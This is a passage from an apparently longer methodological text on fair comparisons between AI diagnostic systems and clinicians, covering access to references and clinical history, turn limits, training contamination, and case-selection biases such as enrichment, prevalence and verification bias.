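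Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of medical practice, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions. The first objection was serious, because nobody knew how much the ban had lowered the physicians' scores. The second is weaker, because luck in picking these 21 cannot explain a gap of 60 points when the best physician scored 41%. The press reported the result without much qualification. Fortune (2025), for example, repeated Microsoft's statement that its system had diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians.

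### What changed when physicians could look things up

The second version appeared in *Science* in October 2026, alongside Microsoft AI's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This version included physicians who could use reference materials. These were textbooks and online references according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), or textbooks and internet search according to Park's *Better than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news article. Neither article mentions whether the physicians could use chatbots, or how the researchers kept them from finding the published cases.

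| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, journal cases | 80% to 85.5% | 83% |
| Physicians with reference materials, journal cases | not tested | 36% |
| Physicians without them, journal cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | not tested | 80% |
| Physicians, emergency cases | not tested | 47% |

The physicians' headline score rose by 16 points, from 19.9% to 36%, but that rise alone can't show that the new rules were responsible, because the physicians, cases and grading may also have changed. The closed-book score of 22% is more informative, since it comes from the same study as the 36% and was obtained under the same kind of rules as the 19.9%. It is only about 2 points above the earlier closed-book score, so reference materials account for about 14 of the 16 points if the physicians with and without them were equally skilled and judged equally hard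 cases. If they were different people, some of the 14 points could reflect skill, and if the same people worked first without references and then with them, some could reflect practice.

With the 14-point improvement, the physicians got almost two-thirds more cases right, but the gap only narrowed from 61 points to 47. The critics were right that the ban handicapped the physicians, but the AI would still have won easily without it.

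The physicians' score of 36% could be too high or too low. If an internet search led some of them to the published case, the score overstates their diagnostic skill. But they worked alone, as Syzov (2026) points out in the Ukrainian news report *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors*, and a hospital team would presumably do better.

The AI side changed too. Syzov reports that MAI-DxO did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI models newer than o3, and that much of its improvement came from stronger underlying models. Yet the newer version's 83% is slightly below the 85.5% that the 2025 version reached with o3. The drop could be due to chance, or the researchers could have changed the settings or the grading. Comparisons within one version are therefore safer than comparisons between the two.

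The physicians trailed by only 33 points on the emergency cases, which were more typical of everyday medicine, so the choice of difficult cases probably contributed to the larger gap on the journal cases. EconoTimes does not specify whether the physicians had reference materials for the emergency cases.

Microsoft also plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This study would come closer to the practice design if the physicians have their usual resources. It would also avoid the problem in the AMIE clinic study if the physicians finish their evaluations before they see the AI's.

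Investigators can let experts consult references without letting them look up the answers. They could give the experts and the AI the same offline library of textbooks and guidelines, or allow the experts to use the internet but block the journal's site and record every search. Most simply, they could use unpublished cases.

Banning reference works makes sense in some studies. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 orthopedic physicians diagnose 40 cases, then diagnose them again on the same day with a language model's suggestions. They could not look anything up during the second round or the break before it. The study was meant to measure the effect of the suggestions, and without the ban, an improvement might have come from a textbook instead. In a contest between AI and physicians, the same ban weakens the physicians.

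### Limits on time and turns

The physicians in the 2025 MAI-DxO study had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, although the journal had selected the cases for their difficulty. Asking participants to complete as many cases as possible can act as a time limit.

A cap on the number of questions is easier to apply equally to both sides. *AgentClinic*, an early benchmark in which a human or an AI questions a simulated patient, allowed 20 interactions before a diagnosis and gave three physicians the same instructions and constraints as the models. The physicians scored 54%, give or take 28.5 points, which was too uncertain to distinguish them from most models of the time. An equal cap can also affect the two sides differently. An AI system may put five questions in one message, while a doctor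 typing quickly may ask one at a time and use the first turn for a greeting.

Han, Chan and colleagues (2026) show in *MedConceal* how much the cap can matter. They tested whether clinicians and AI systems could draw out worries that patients keep to themselves, such as fear of a treatment or trouble paying for it. They built 300 simulated patients from public conversations on a Reddit forum where doctors answer medical questions. Both sides saw the same summary of each patient but not the hidden concerns, which the simulator revealed only in response to suitable questions. One task was to uncover the concerns and list them. The other was to address the main concern and guide the patient toward a recommended plan.

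The 159 clinicians, recruited online and mostly early in their careers, had ten minutes per conversation and took an average of 8.2 turns. Han and colleagues therefore ran each AI system with a limit of eight turns, and then with a limit of 20.

In the second task, the clinicians succeeded with 42.7% of patients. With eight turns, the best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded with 29.3%. With 20 turns, Claude reached 33.3%, and Doctor-R1, a model trained to conduct medical interviews, rose from 15.0% to 42.7%. The turn limit therefore determined whether the best AI system clearly trailed the clinicians or tied with them.

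The effect was even larger in the first task. The clinicians got patients to reveal 55.8% of their concerns, slightly more than the best AI system did in eight turns (52.2%), but one small medical model reached 94.4% when it could continue for up to 20 turns. The clinicians and AI systems also had to list the concerns correctly afterward. On a combined score for accuracy and completeness, the clinicians stayed slightly ahead of the best AI system, 0.523 to 0.512, even when the AI systems had up to 20 turns.

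Neither turn limit puts the AI and the clinicians on exactly equal terms. Eight turns was a hard stop for the AI but only an average for the clinicians, who could keep going with a patient who needed more time. Twenty turns favored the AI, because the clinicians still had to type within a ten-minute limit. No clinicians were given more time, so the study shows that some AI systems gain from extra turns but not whether clinicians would too.

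Extra turns also help only if the AI uses them to gather information. Doctor-R1 and the clinicians each succeeded with 128 patients, but only 63 of those patients were the same. In the 65 cases where only the clinicians succeeded, Doctor-R1 used 89% of its turns to reassure the patient or explain a plan and less than 1% to ask about concerns.

The limit should reflect what is scarce in the setting the claim is about. A clinic appointment has a fixed length, so a time limit suits a claim about clinics. A patient at home can chat with an AI system for as long as they are willing, so a claim about that use could allow the system more turns, but the investigators should report how much of the patient's time it took. When they can't justify a single limit, they can test both sides at several limits and report how the scores change.

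### Cases the model has met before

Developers train a language model on a collection of text that ends at a certain date, the training cutoff. If the collection includes a test case and its solution, the model may recall the answer without working it out. This problem, called training contamination, breaks information parity just as showing one side the answer key would. A summary of the case on a teaching website could be enough to cause it, even if the model never saw the original article.

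Cases published after a model's training cutoff can't have been in its training text. Partly for this reason, Nori and colleagues chose the most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, for their hidden test set. Most of these 56 cases were published after the cutoffs of the models they tested. They also kept the cases from the development team until the methods were final, so nobody could adjust the system to fit them. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 as on the 248 older cases. If it had scored well on the older cases by remembering them, it should have done worse on the new ones.

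This is good evidence against contamination if the new cases were as hard as the old ones. If they were easier, the AI's score might not drop even though it had memorized answers to the old cases. Comparing experts' scores on both sets can show whether the difficulty changed. Suppose an AI scores 85% on old cases and 75% on new ones, while experts who have seen neither set score 40% and 38%. The new cases seem slightly harder, which might account for about two of the ten points the AI lost, and contamination would be the most likely explanation for the rest. The physicians in the 2025 study judged only the 56 new cases, so this check was not possible.

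Each generation of models tends to have a later cutoff, so cases that were new to one generation may not be new to the next. Cases from 2024 and 2025, for example, may no longer be new to the models in the 2026 study. Investigators need to find fresh cases for each generation and check when each case first became public, which may be months before the journal article if doctors presented it at a conference. The cutoff offers no protection if the AI can search the web during the test, so investigators then have to block or record its searches, just as they would for the experts.

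The AI systems may have trained on some of MedConceal's source conversations too, since these were public and date from 2013 to early 2026. Han and colleagues rewrote the conversations as patient profiles, which makes recall harder but not impossible. Contamination would have favored the AI systems, so it can't explain the clinicians' lead at eight turns, but it might have helped Doctor-R1 match them at 20.

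Experts may also have seen a case before. A physician who subscribes to the New England Journal of Medicine might remember a striking case published there. Investigators can ask after each case whether the expert recognized it, and report both sides' results with and without the recognized cases. Using unpublished hospital records avoids most of the problem, but investigators must protect patients' privacy and get the AI company to agree not to keep the records or train on them. Without that agreement, the cases may be usable only once.

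## How clinical history changes radiologists' accuracy

When a doctor requests a scan, the request normally includes some clinical history, such as the patient's symptoms, past illnesses and test results, and often the diagnosis the doctor suspects. Researchers have been testing whether this information helps radiologists since the 1960s. If it makes little difference, a study can fairly compare radiologists with an image-only AI by showing both only the scan, but if it makes a big difference, the AI may do better because the radiologists were denied information they normally have.

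Clinical history can lower radiologists' threshold for calling a scan positive. It can also give them information that distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones.

### How history moves the threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, helps separate the two effects. Suppose a radiologist forms an impression of how abnormal each scan looks. The impressions follow a bell curve centered on 0 for healthy patients and one centered on 2 for diseased patients, both with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some healthy scans look worse than some diseased ones, and any threshold for calling a scan abnormal will produce errors.

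Suppose also that a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad. The radiologist then makes the fewest errors by calling a scan positive whenever disease is more likely than not, given the impression, *x*, and the chance of disease before anyone looks at the scan, *p*. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease are the prior odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how likely a diseased scan is to give the impression *x* divided by how likely a healthy scan is to give it. For these two curves the ratio is e^(2*x* − 2). Disease is more likely than not when the odds are above 1, so the best threshold is *x* = 1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*).

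| Chance of disease before the scan | Best threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 98% |
| 40% | 1.20 | 79% | 89% |

If the request mentions a cough and a fever, and these raise the chance of disease from 10% to 40%, the radiologist should lower the threshold from 2.10 to 1.20. The radiologist then finds far more disease but also raises more false alarms. The scans look the same as before, and both operating points lie on the same ROC curve, with an AUC of 0.92. If investigators told the readers that every patient in the test had a cough and a fever, the only effect would be this lower threshold. A study that reported only sensitivity would wrongly suggest that the history made the readers much more accurate.

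### How history adds information

In practice, histories differ from one patient to the next. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a cough and a fever and 100 without. In the first group, 40 patients have the disease, and in the second, 10 do. A radiologist without the histories can know at best that a quarter of the patients are ill, so the best single threshold is 1.55. A radiologist with the histories can use 1.20 for the first group and 2.10 for the second.

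| | Without histories | With histories |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 67% | 72% |
| Specificity | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Errors among the 200 patients | 25 | 22 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Sensitivity and specificity both rise, which changing a single threshold could not achieve. They rise because the radiologist is more suspicious of patients with a cough or fever, not because the radiologist reads scans better. These symptoms are weak evidence of disease, and would give an AUC of 0.70 without any scan. The AUC rises only if the radiologist's ratings also reflect the history, so that a doubtful scan gets a higher rating if the patient has a cough.

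A history that only shifts the threshold for one patient can therefore add information across a set of patients, if the histories differ and are related to the disease. Some histories probably do more. If the patient can point to where it hurts, the radiologist knows where to look for a hairline fracture and may see one they would otherwise have missed. In the model, this would push the two curves further apart.

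### What the reviews found

*Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 articles in which the same readers judged the same tests with and without clinical information. Eleven compared AUCs, and the other five reported only sensitivity and specificity. Overall, the information made readers more accurate, and it did not make them significantly less accurate in any article. In some, sensitivity improved without any loss of specificity, as in the second example above.

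The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used real clinical information than in the six in which investigators made up plausible information, probably because an invented history points to the diagnosis more clearly than a hurried request form does. In one study of spine MRI and abdominal CT, readers judged that incomplete or inaccurate requests could have affected the interpretation of 135 of 315 scans.

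Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020) reviewed that study and 19 others in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*. Sixteen of the 20 dealt with accuracy. The reviewers concluded that history makes radiologists more accurate and more confident and takes little extra time, but the studies were too different to pool and had a median quality score of only 4 out of 9. The review also slightly overstates the benefit. Its text includes a study of children's chest X-rays among those in which history improved the AUC, but one of its tables records more false positives and a slight fall in overall performance for that study. Another apparent gain, from 38% to 52% sensitivity for strokes on CT, comes from comparing patients whose requests mentioned a possible stroke with patients whose requests did not. The first group may have had more obvious strokes.

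The most recent of these reviews, by Kehn Yapp and colleagues in 2022, covered 22 studies. According to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*, performance improved with history in 15 of them, did not change significantly in six and fell in one. These counts don't measure the size of the gains, and some of the six studies may have been too small to detect a gain.

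Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, were more skeptical, and doubted that missing histories could explain why readers did worse in the laboratory than in the clinic. Their review of how laboratory conditions affect readers left out experiments on individual patients' histories because Loy and Irwig had already covered those, and they cited that earlier review as evidence that the effect is small. However, one of the 12 studies they included suggests that histories explain part of the difference. Two specialists judged ultrasound images of esophageal and pancreatic cancers less accurately in the laboratory than in the clinic, but the gap narrowed when they had the clinical information.

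The reviews agree that clinical history usually improves radiologists' accuracy but differ on how much. They probably include many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Where history helps and where it doesn't

Individual experiments suggest that the gain depends on what the history contains. The figures in this table come from Castillo and colleagues' review.

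| Images | Readers and cases | Extra information | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injured limbs | 7 readers, 50 cases | Exact site of the symptoms | 72% correct | 80% correct |
| Feet, some with subtle fractures | 7 readers, 226 cases | Drawing of where it hurt | Sensitivity 67%, specificity 93% | Sensitivity 73%, specificity 94% |
| Children's chests and abdomens | 9 readers, 64 cases | Relevant history | AUC 0.675 | AUC 0.745 |
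| Various X-rays | 8 readers, 109 cases | Request and patient chart | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.84 |
| Chests | 5 readers, 247 cases | General history | No significant difference | |
| Heads, for signs of stroke (CT) | 6 readers, 45 cases | Which side of the body was weak | No significant difference | |

Knowing where it hurt helped readers in both experiments on injuries, even though the limb readers already had a simple description such as "injured hand" and the foot readers had a written history.

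The chest experiment is the best evidence that history does not improve accuracy. In 1990, Good, Cooperstein and colleagues had four radiologists read 247 chest X-rays with and without the history, and found no significant gain. The entry in the table appears to be a companion paper on the same films with five readers. It found that history made no significant difference for collapsed lungs, lung nodules or interstitial disease (damage to the tissue around the air sacs) when each was analyzed separately (P > 0.35). A general history may not help much with a finding that is either visible on the film or not. Similarly, in another chest experiment, knowing the tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complex lesions but not simple nodules.

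The timing of the history can matter too. In the experiment on children's X-rays, readers reached 0.745 when they got the history before looking at the film, 0.693 when they got it only after inspecting the film, and 0.675 without it. The difference between the last two was not significant. If readers simply combined the history with what they had seen, as in the model above, the order should make no difference. The result suggests that history also guides where radiologists look and what they notice. A study that reveals the history only at the end, or asks readers to revise a finished answer, may therefore underestimate the value of the history.

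The largest AUC gain in the table, from 0.75 to 0.84, comes from *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation*. Song, Song and colleagues had three pairs of trainees and one pair of qualified radiologists read every film first without the history and then with it. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the films again, a problem that randomizing the order would have avoided.

It's unclear whether experience makes radiologists less dependent on history. In Song and colleagues' study, readers at various levels of experience improved with history. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a small study of cancer scans, experienced readers gained less than the trainee, but there were only two experienced readers and one trainee.

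Evidence from routine work is scarce and hard to interpret. Ridley's *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* describes a remote radiology company's review of more than 800 emergency cases. Poor histories were not associated with more errors or more serious ones, and cases with errors were more likely to have detailed histories. The researchers think doctors write more about complicated patients, whose scans are also harder to read. If so, the review cannot show how the quality of the history affects readings of the same scans, which would take an experiment.

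### An experiment that varied both history and AI help

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues report the largest such experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them from companies that interpret scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and used 324 patients' chest X-rays from Stanford University's health system. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results available when the doctor ordered the X-ray. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 that used only the image.

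Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 cases once each, 15 under each condition, with the conditions in random order. Another 33 read 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 cases without the AI's predictions and then again with them. For each case, the radiologists gave the probability that various findings were present. The main analysis covered two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

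Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, a hospital in New York, set the reference standard using both the X-ray and the history. Each finding was coded as 1 (present) if their average probability was above 50%, and 0 otherwise. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each radiologist's probability was from this standard. With the X-ray alone, the average distance was 0.226. Adding the history reduced it by 0.009, or 4%, a statistically significant difference (P < 0.05).

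The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, although the radiologists moved their estimates toward them. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and overlooked how much its evidence overlapped with their own, since both came from the same image.

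The gain from history is small and may be partly a threshold effect. Only about 15% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who lowered every probability by 1.3 percentage points would also cut the average distance by about 0.009 without telling patients apart any better. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted the radiologists' probabilities to match how often the findings were present, the gain from history shrank to 0.002 (standard error 0.003).

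The choice of reference standard also affects the result. Specialists who have read the history are more likely to agree with radiologists who have also read it, whether or not the history suggests the correct diagnosis. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by replacing the five specialists with the combined opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment. The gain from history was 0.014 when those radiologists had seen the history, but it disappeared when they had seen only the X-ray. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so it's hard to say which standard is closer to the truth.

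In the experiment, having the history did not always make radiologists more accurate than the AI. The AI's AUC across the two main findings was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. On each finding separately, it beat 69% of them even when they had the history and it did not. The ranking also depended on the reference standard, and the AI beat only 43% when the other participants with histories supplied the correct answers. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the judgments of radiologists with the history reached an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' judgments contained information that the AI's predictions lacked. CheXpert is now old, so its rank is weak evidence about current systems.

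### Does history bias radiologists?

Some researchers withhold the history. For *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking* (2020), a radiologist read 1,083 chest X-rays without knowing why doctors had ordered them, because the researchers wanted an "objective" interpretation of the images. *The role of clinical history in the interpretation of chest radiographs* (2021) warns that history can bias the people who report on X-rays, for example through anchoring, the tendency to stick with a first impression despite later evidence. It advises them to develop strategies against such bias.

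Clinical history can mislead radiologists. In an early experiment that Castillo and colleagues reviewed, readers of chest X-rays found 84% of the subtle abnormalities when the history suggested them and 38% when the history was unrelated. But the history had also suggested all nine false positives. In the study of children's chest X-rays, radiologists reported more signs of a lung infection on ambiguous normal films if the history suggested one. Boone and colleagues describe a test in which 129 doctors at a conference judged five gastroscopies (examinations of the stomach with a camera). Two were identical but came with misleading information, and only 23% of the doctors gave both the same diagnosis.

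These results are a good reason to check histories for errors, but extra false alarms alone are not evidence of bias. In the example above, 40 of the 100 patients with a cough and a fever have the disease. With the strict threshold of 2.10, the radiologist would miss about 22 of them and raise one false alarm. With the threshold of 1.20, the radiologist would miss eight or nine and raise seven false alarms, so total errors would fall from about 23 to about 15. An investigator who looked only at the healthy patients would see only the extra false alarms and wrongly conclude that the history had made the radiologist less accurate.

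Clinical history causes harmful bias when radiologists lower their threshold by more than the history justifies, or trust a history that is wrong. Experiments with misleading histories or ambiguous films are designed to provoke this bias, so they show that it can happen, but not how often. With more ordinary information, Loy and Irwig found no significant loss of accuracy in any article they reviewed. But requests are sometimes wrong. In one CT study in Castillo and colleagues' review, radiologists changed 19 of 100 reports after seeing the request. Ten reports became more accurate, but the report got worse in three of the five cases with an incorrect request.

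For a comparison with AI, it may not matter much whether clinical history improves or reduces radiologists' accuracy overall. If the claim is about radiologists at work, any bias from the histories they get there is part of their normal performance.

In *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* (2006), Irwig, Macaskill and colleagues argue that comparing readings with and without prior information can make the information look helpful when it isn't. The doctor who ordered the scan already knows the history. If the radiologist allows for a cough, for example, and the doctor then allows for it again, the patient may be worse off. Irwig's group proposes measuring the combined accuracy of the history and the reading, with and without the radiologist knowing the history. Boone and colleagues report that the group applied this method to 480 women who had both a mammogram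 and an ultrasound scan. Readers who had seen the mammogram were 4.6% more sensitive on the ultrasound, but the difference was much smaller when the researchers compared the combined accuracy of the two tests.

The same holds in the 200-patient example. A doctor who used Bayes' rule to combine the histories with ratings from a radiologist who hadn't seen them would reach an AUC of 0.94, the same as a radiologist who had used the histories directly. In that idealized case, withholding the history from the radiologist does not harm patients, because the doctor takes it into account later. Real doctors are unlikely to combine the evidence so well, and the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment combined the AI's predictions with their other evidence badly.

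### What this means for comparisons with AI

When an image-only AI beats radiologists who had no clinical histories, how much of its lead would remain in a hospital depends on how much histories help radiologists with that task. The AUC gains of 0.07 and 0.09 in the experiments above are larger than many AI systems' leads. For example, the mammography system compared with 101 radiologists led by only 0.026. Missing histories matter relatively little for screening mammograms, because most of the women have no symptoms to report. But on emergency X-rays, a lead of that size over radiologists who didn't know where the patient was hurt would be poor evidence that the AI was better than radiologists in ordinary practice.

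Researchers can create this problem even when they have readings made with a clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses Agarwal and colleagues' data to test a method for deciding when to rely on the AI, a radiologist or both. It leaves out every reading made with a history, so the AI's predictions are paired with 2,385 readings by radiologists who saw only the X-ray. The paper mentions that readings with history could be included, perhaps at an additional cost. Leaving them out suits a test of the method, but anyone who used the same data to compare the AI's accuracy with radiologists' would be putting the radiologists at a disadvantage.

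The simplest remedy is to give the radiologists the history from the real request, including its gaps and errors, before they see the image. If that is impractical for every case, investigators can have the radiologists read a random subset both with and without histories and measure the difference, which is a small version of the factorial design described earlier. Each radiologist should read half of that subset with the history first and half without it first, with a few weeks between the two sessions.

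AI systems such as MIRA and the newer version of AMIE can also use patient information beyond the image. An early chest X-ray system from a group led by Firas Khader at University Hospital Aachen combined images with other patient data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study supports use of transformer models to aid image interpretations*. Edenmed's *The initial steps of multimodal AI in radiology* reports that the system had a mean AUC of 0.70 with X-rays alone and 0.72 with clinical data alone, both significantly lower than with the two together.

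When an AI system can read patient records, withholding them handicaps the AI as well as the radiologists, and the results can't be used to predict how either would perform with them. Both sides should get the record as it stood when the doctor ordered the scan. Later notes often contain the diagnosis, and an AI that can search thousands of pages is more likely to find it than a radiologist with a few minutes per case.

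Running the AI on the record without the image is also useful. If it does almost as well, its lead over the radiologists comes mainly from the notes and is weak evidence of how well it reads scans. A few cases with deliberately wrong histories would show whether the AI or the radiologists are more easily misled. The experiments on radiologists give a rough idea of how often wrong histories would mislead them, but an AI trained on records in which the doctor's suspicion was usually right could be just as vulnerable.

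## Choosing the cases

Even when both sides have the same information about each patient, the choice of which patients to include can widen, hide or reverse an AI system's lead.

### The target population

The target population is the group of patients, or of tasks, that the claim covers. Its description should include why the patients were examined, where, and in what years. Women at routine screening and women with a lump both have mammograms. Cancer is far more common in women with a lump, and their tumors tend to be larger, so a win in one group is weak evidence about the other.

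The most direct way to represent a population is to include every patient over some period (a consecutive sample) or to pick patients at random. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers two full rounds of a screening program, with 272,008 mammograms from 158,732 women. A study of this size was feasible because radiologists had already read the mammograms, so the researchers only had to run the AI on them.

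A study that needs new readings can rarely use cases at their natural prevalence. Screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. To see 100 cancers, each radiologist would have to read at least 25,000 mammograms, which would take five years at 5,000 a year.

### Enriched samples

Two hundred ordinary screening mammograms would probably contain one cancer or none, too few to measure sensitivity. Investigators therefore enrich the sample by including more diseased or difficult cases than they would see in practice. Mammograms from 100 women with cancer and 100 healthy women take the same time to read and measure both sensitivity and specificity reasonably well. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) reviewed 12 studies in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening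 programmes*. Five were laboratory studies with enriched samples, in which 520 of the 1,086 women had cancer.

Enrichment also raises the share of alarms that are real, sometimes dramatically. Suppose an AI has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1,000 people take the test:

| | 50% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 500 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 450 | 9 |
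| False alarms | 50 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 8% |

A press release that reports the 90% from an enriched study would badly mislead a screening program.

The proportion of diseased cases can even change which side has the higher share of correct answers. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, while a radiologist has 80% and 92%. If half the cases have the disease, the AI is right on 87.5% of them and the radiologist on 86%. If only 1% have it, the AI is right on about 80% and the radiologist on about 92%. Enriching the test set with diseased cases favors whichever side flags more cases, because a smaller share of the cases can produce false alarms.

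### The prevalence effect

Enrichment can also change how people read cases. In a laboratory search task in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did and 30% when one in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Trueblood (2019) found a similar pattern when participants looked at pictures of blood cells for blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukemia. Students who saw mostly blasts raised more false alarms, and those who rarely saw blasts missed more of them. Medical laboratory professionals also raised more false alarms when 90% of the pictures showed blasts than when 50% did.

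Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran the best-known test with radiologists, reported in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast radiologists at a large academic hospital. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms there showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

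| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on healthy women | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

The setting changed along with the prevalence, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Evans and colleagues considered it impossible to vary prevalence alone, because radiologists would notice a sudden rise in cancers at work and nobody could read thousands of extra healthy mammograms in a laboratory. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real.

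A lower threshold probably explains only part of the gap. On the bell-curve model described earlier, lowering the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would have raised the share of cancers found from 70% to about 77%, not 88%. Either the radiologists were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the laboratory, or chance widened the gap, which is plausible with 50 cancers.

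In 2003, however, David Gur's group varied the prevalence in a laboratory and found no change in readers' AUC. In 2008, the group reanalyzed the data and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence. Both results can be true if prevalence changes only readers' threshold for calling a case abnormal. Gur's study of the laboratory effect found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the laboratory, the opposite of what Evans and colleagues saw. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. The threshold shift has better support than any loss of skill at low prevalence.

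### An AI whose threshold stays put

If an AI scores each scan separately and its developers fix the threshold, its sensitivity on a given set of cancers doesn't depend on how many healthy scans surround them. Suppose such a system finds 80% of the cancers that Evans and colleagues used. It would trail the radiologists in the laboratory (80% against 88%) but outperform them in the clinic (80% against 70%).

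Enriched studies are therefore likely to understate the AI's advantage in sensitivity and overstate its advantage in specificity. Comparing AUCs removes most of this distortion if enrichment changes only the readers' threshold. Readers' ratings can also drift within a session. In the three largest enriched studies covered by *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, the average rating for abnormal cases fell as the session went on.

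A fixed threshold can be set at the wrong value. In the same bell-curve model, the threshold that produces the fewest errors when half the cases are diseased has a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. In a program that screens 10,000 people, 100 of them ill, it would find 84 of the ill people and raise about 1,570 false alarms. Developers should choose the threshold for the prevalence the claim is about, and the study should test the AI at that threshold.

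Enrichment seems to matter less for the AI's own AUC. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives pooled AUCs of 0.891 for five enriched studies and 0.889 for nine consecutive ones. These figures show no sign of a large effect, but the large differences between individual systems and programs could have hidden a modest one.

A language model that gets each case in a new conversation can't tell from earlier cases how common a disease is in the set. Its instructions can still affect its answers, for example by describing the cases as difficult. Giving the experts and the model the same description of the case set avoids one source of unequal expectations.

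### Spectrum bias

Spectrum bias arises when the diseased cases in a study are easier or harder than those in the target population, or when the healthy ones are. Healthy volunteers, for example, are easier to clear than patients with another illness that looks similar. In this made-up example, the AI is better with small tumors and the radiologists with large ones:

| | AI's sensitivity | Radiologists' sensitivity |
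|---|---|---|
| Large tumors | 90% | 98% |
| Small tumors | 75% | 65% |
| Study set, 80% large | 87% | 91% |
| Screening program, 40% large | 81% | 78% |

The choice of cases can make radiologists outperform an AI system in a study even if they would do worse than it in the screening program. It could also bias a comparison in the AI's favor. In two of the studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed, a radiologist had removed images with obvious signs of cancer. Both studies tested AI as an aid, but in a head-to-head comparison the same filter would remove the cancers that radiologists almost never miss.

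### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when the decision to do the definitive test depends on the opinion of one of the judges being compared. In an archive of mammograms, women usually had a biopsy only if the original radiologist suspected cancer. If the AI flags a cancer that the radiologist missed, investigators learn that the AI was right only if the cancer is diagnosed later.

Suppose 100 women have cancer. The radiologist and the AI each find 75 of the cancers, and 60 of these are the same. Biopsies confirm all 75 of the radiologist's cancers. Follow-up reveals 60% of the 25 cancers the radiologist missed, including nine of the 15 that only the AI found. The archive then contains 90 known cancers. The radiologist appears to have found 75 of 90 (83%) and the AI 69 of 90 (77%), though they are equally good. The other six cancers that only the AI found count as false alarms.

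This makes the most striking result in Freeman and colleagues' review harder to interpret. In three studies that compared AI with the original radiologists' decisions for a total of 79,910 women, 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than the joint decision of two or more. In the five small laboratory studies, all five systems did better than the radiologists, whether the systems were used alone or as an aid. Enrichment can't fully explain the difference, because two of the three large studies were also enriched, with cancer in 22.2% and 8.4% of the women. Verification bias probably favored the original radiologists in the large studies, while the laboratory conditions and the choice of cases may have lowered the radiologists' accuracy in the small ones. The AI systems also differed between the two groups of studies.

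Longer follow-up reduces the bias because more of the missed cancers are diagnosed. Freeman and colleagues point out that a prospective study largely avoids it, because a woman gets further tests if either the AI or a radiologist flags her. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes one such trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in Stockholm. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04) and met the trial's test for non-inferiority. That is much better than the archive studies suggest, though newer software may account for some of the improvement.

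### Cases picked for their difficulty

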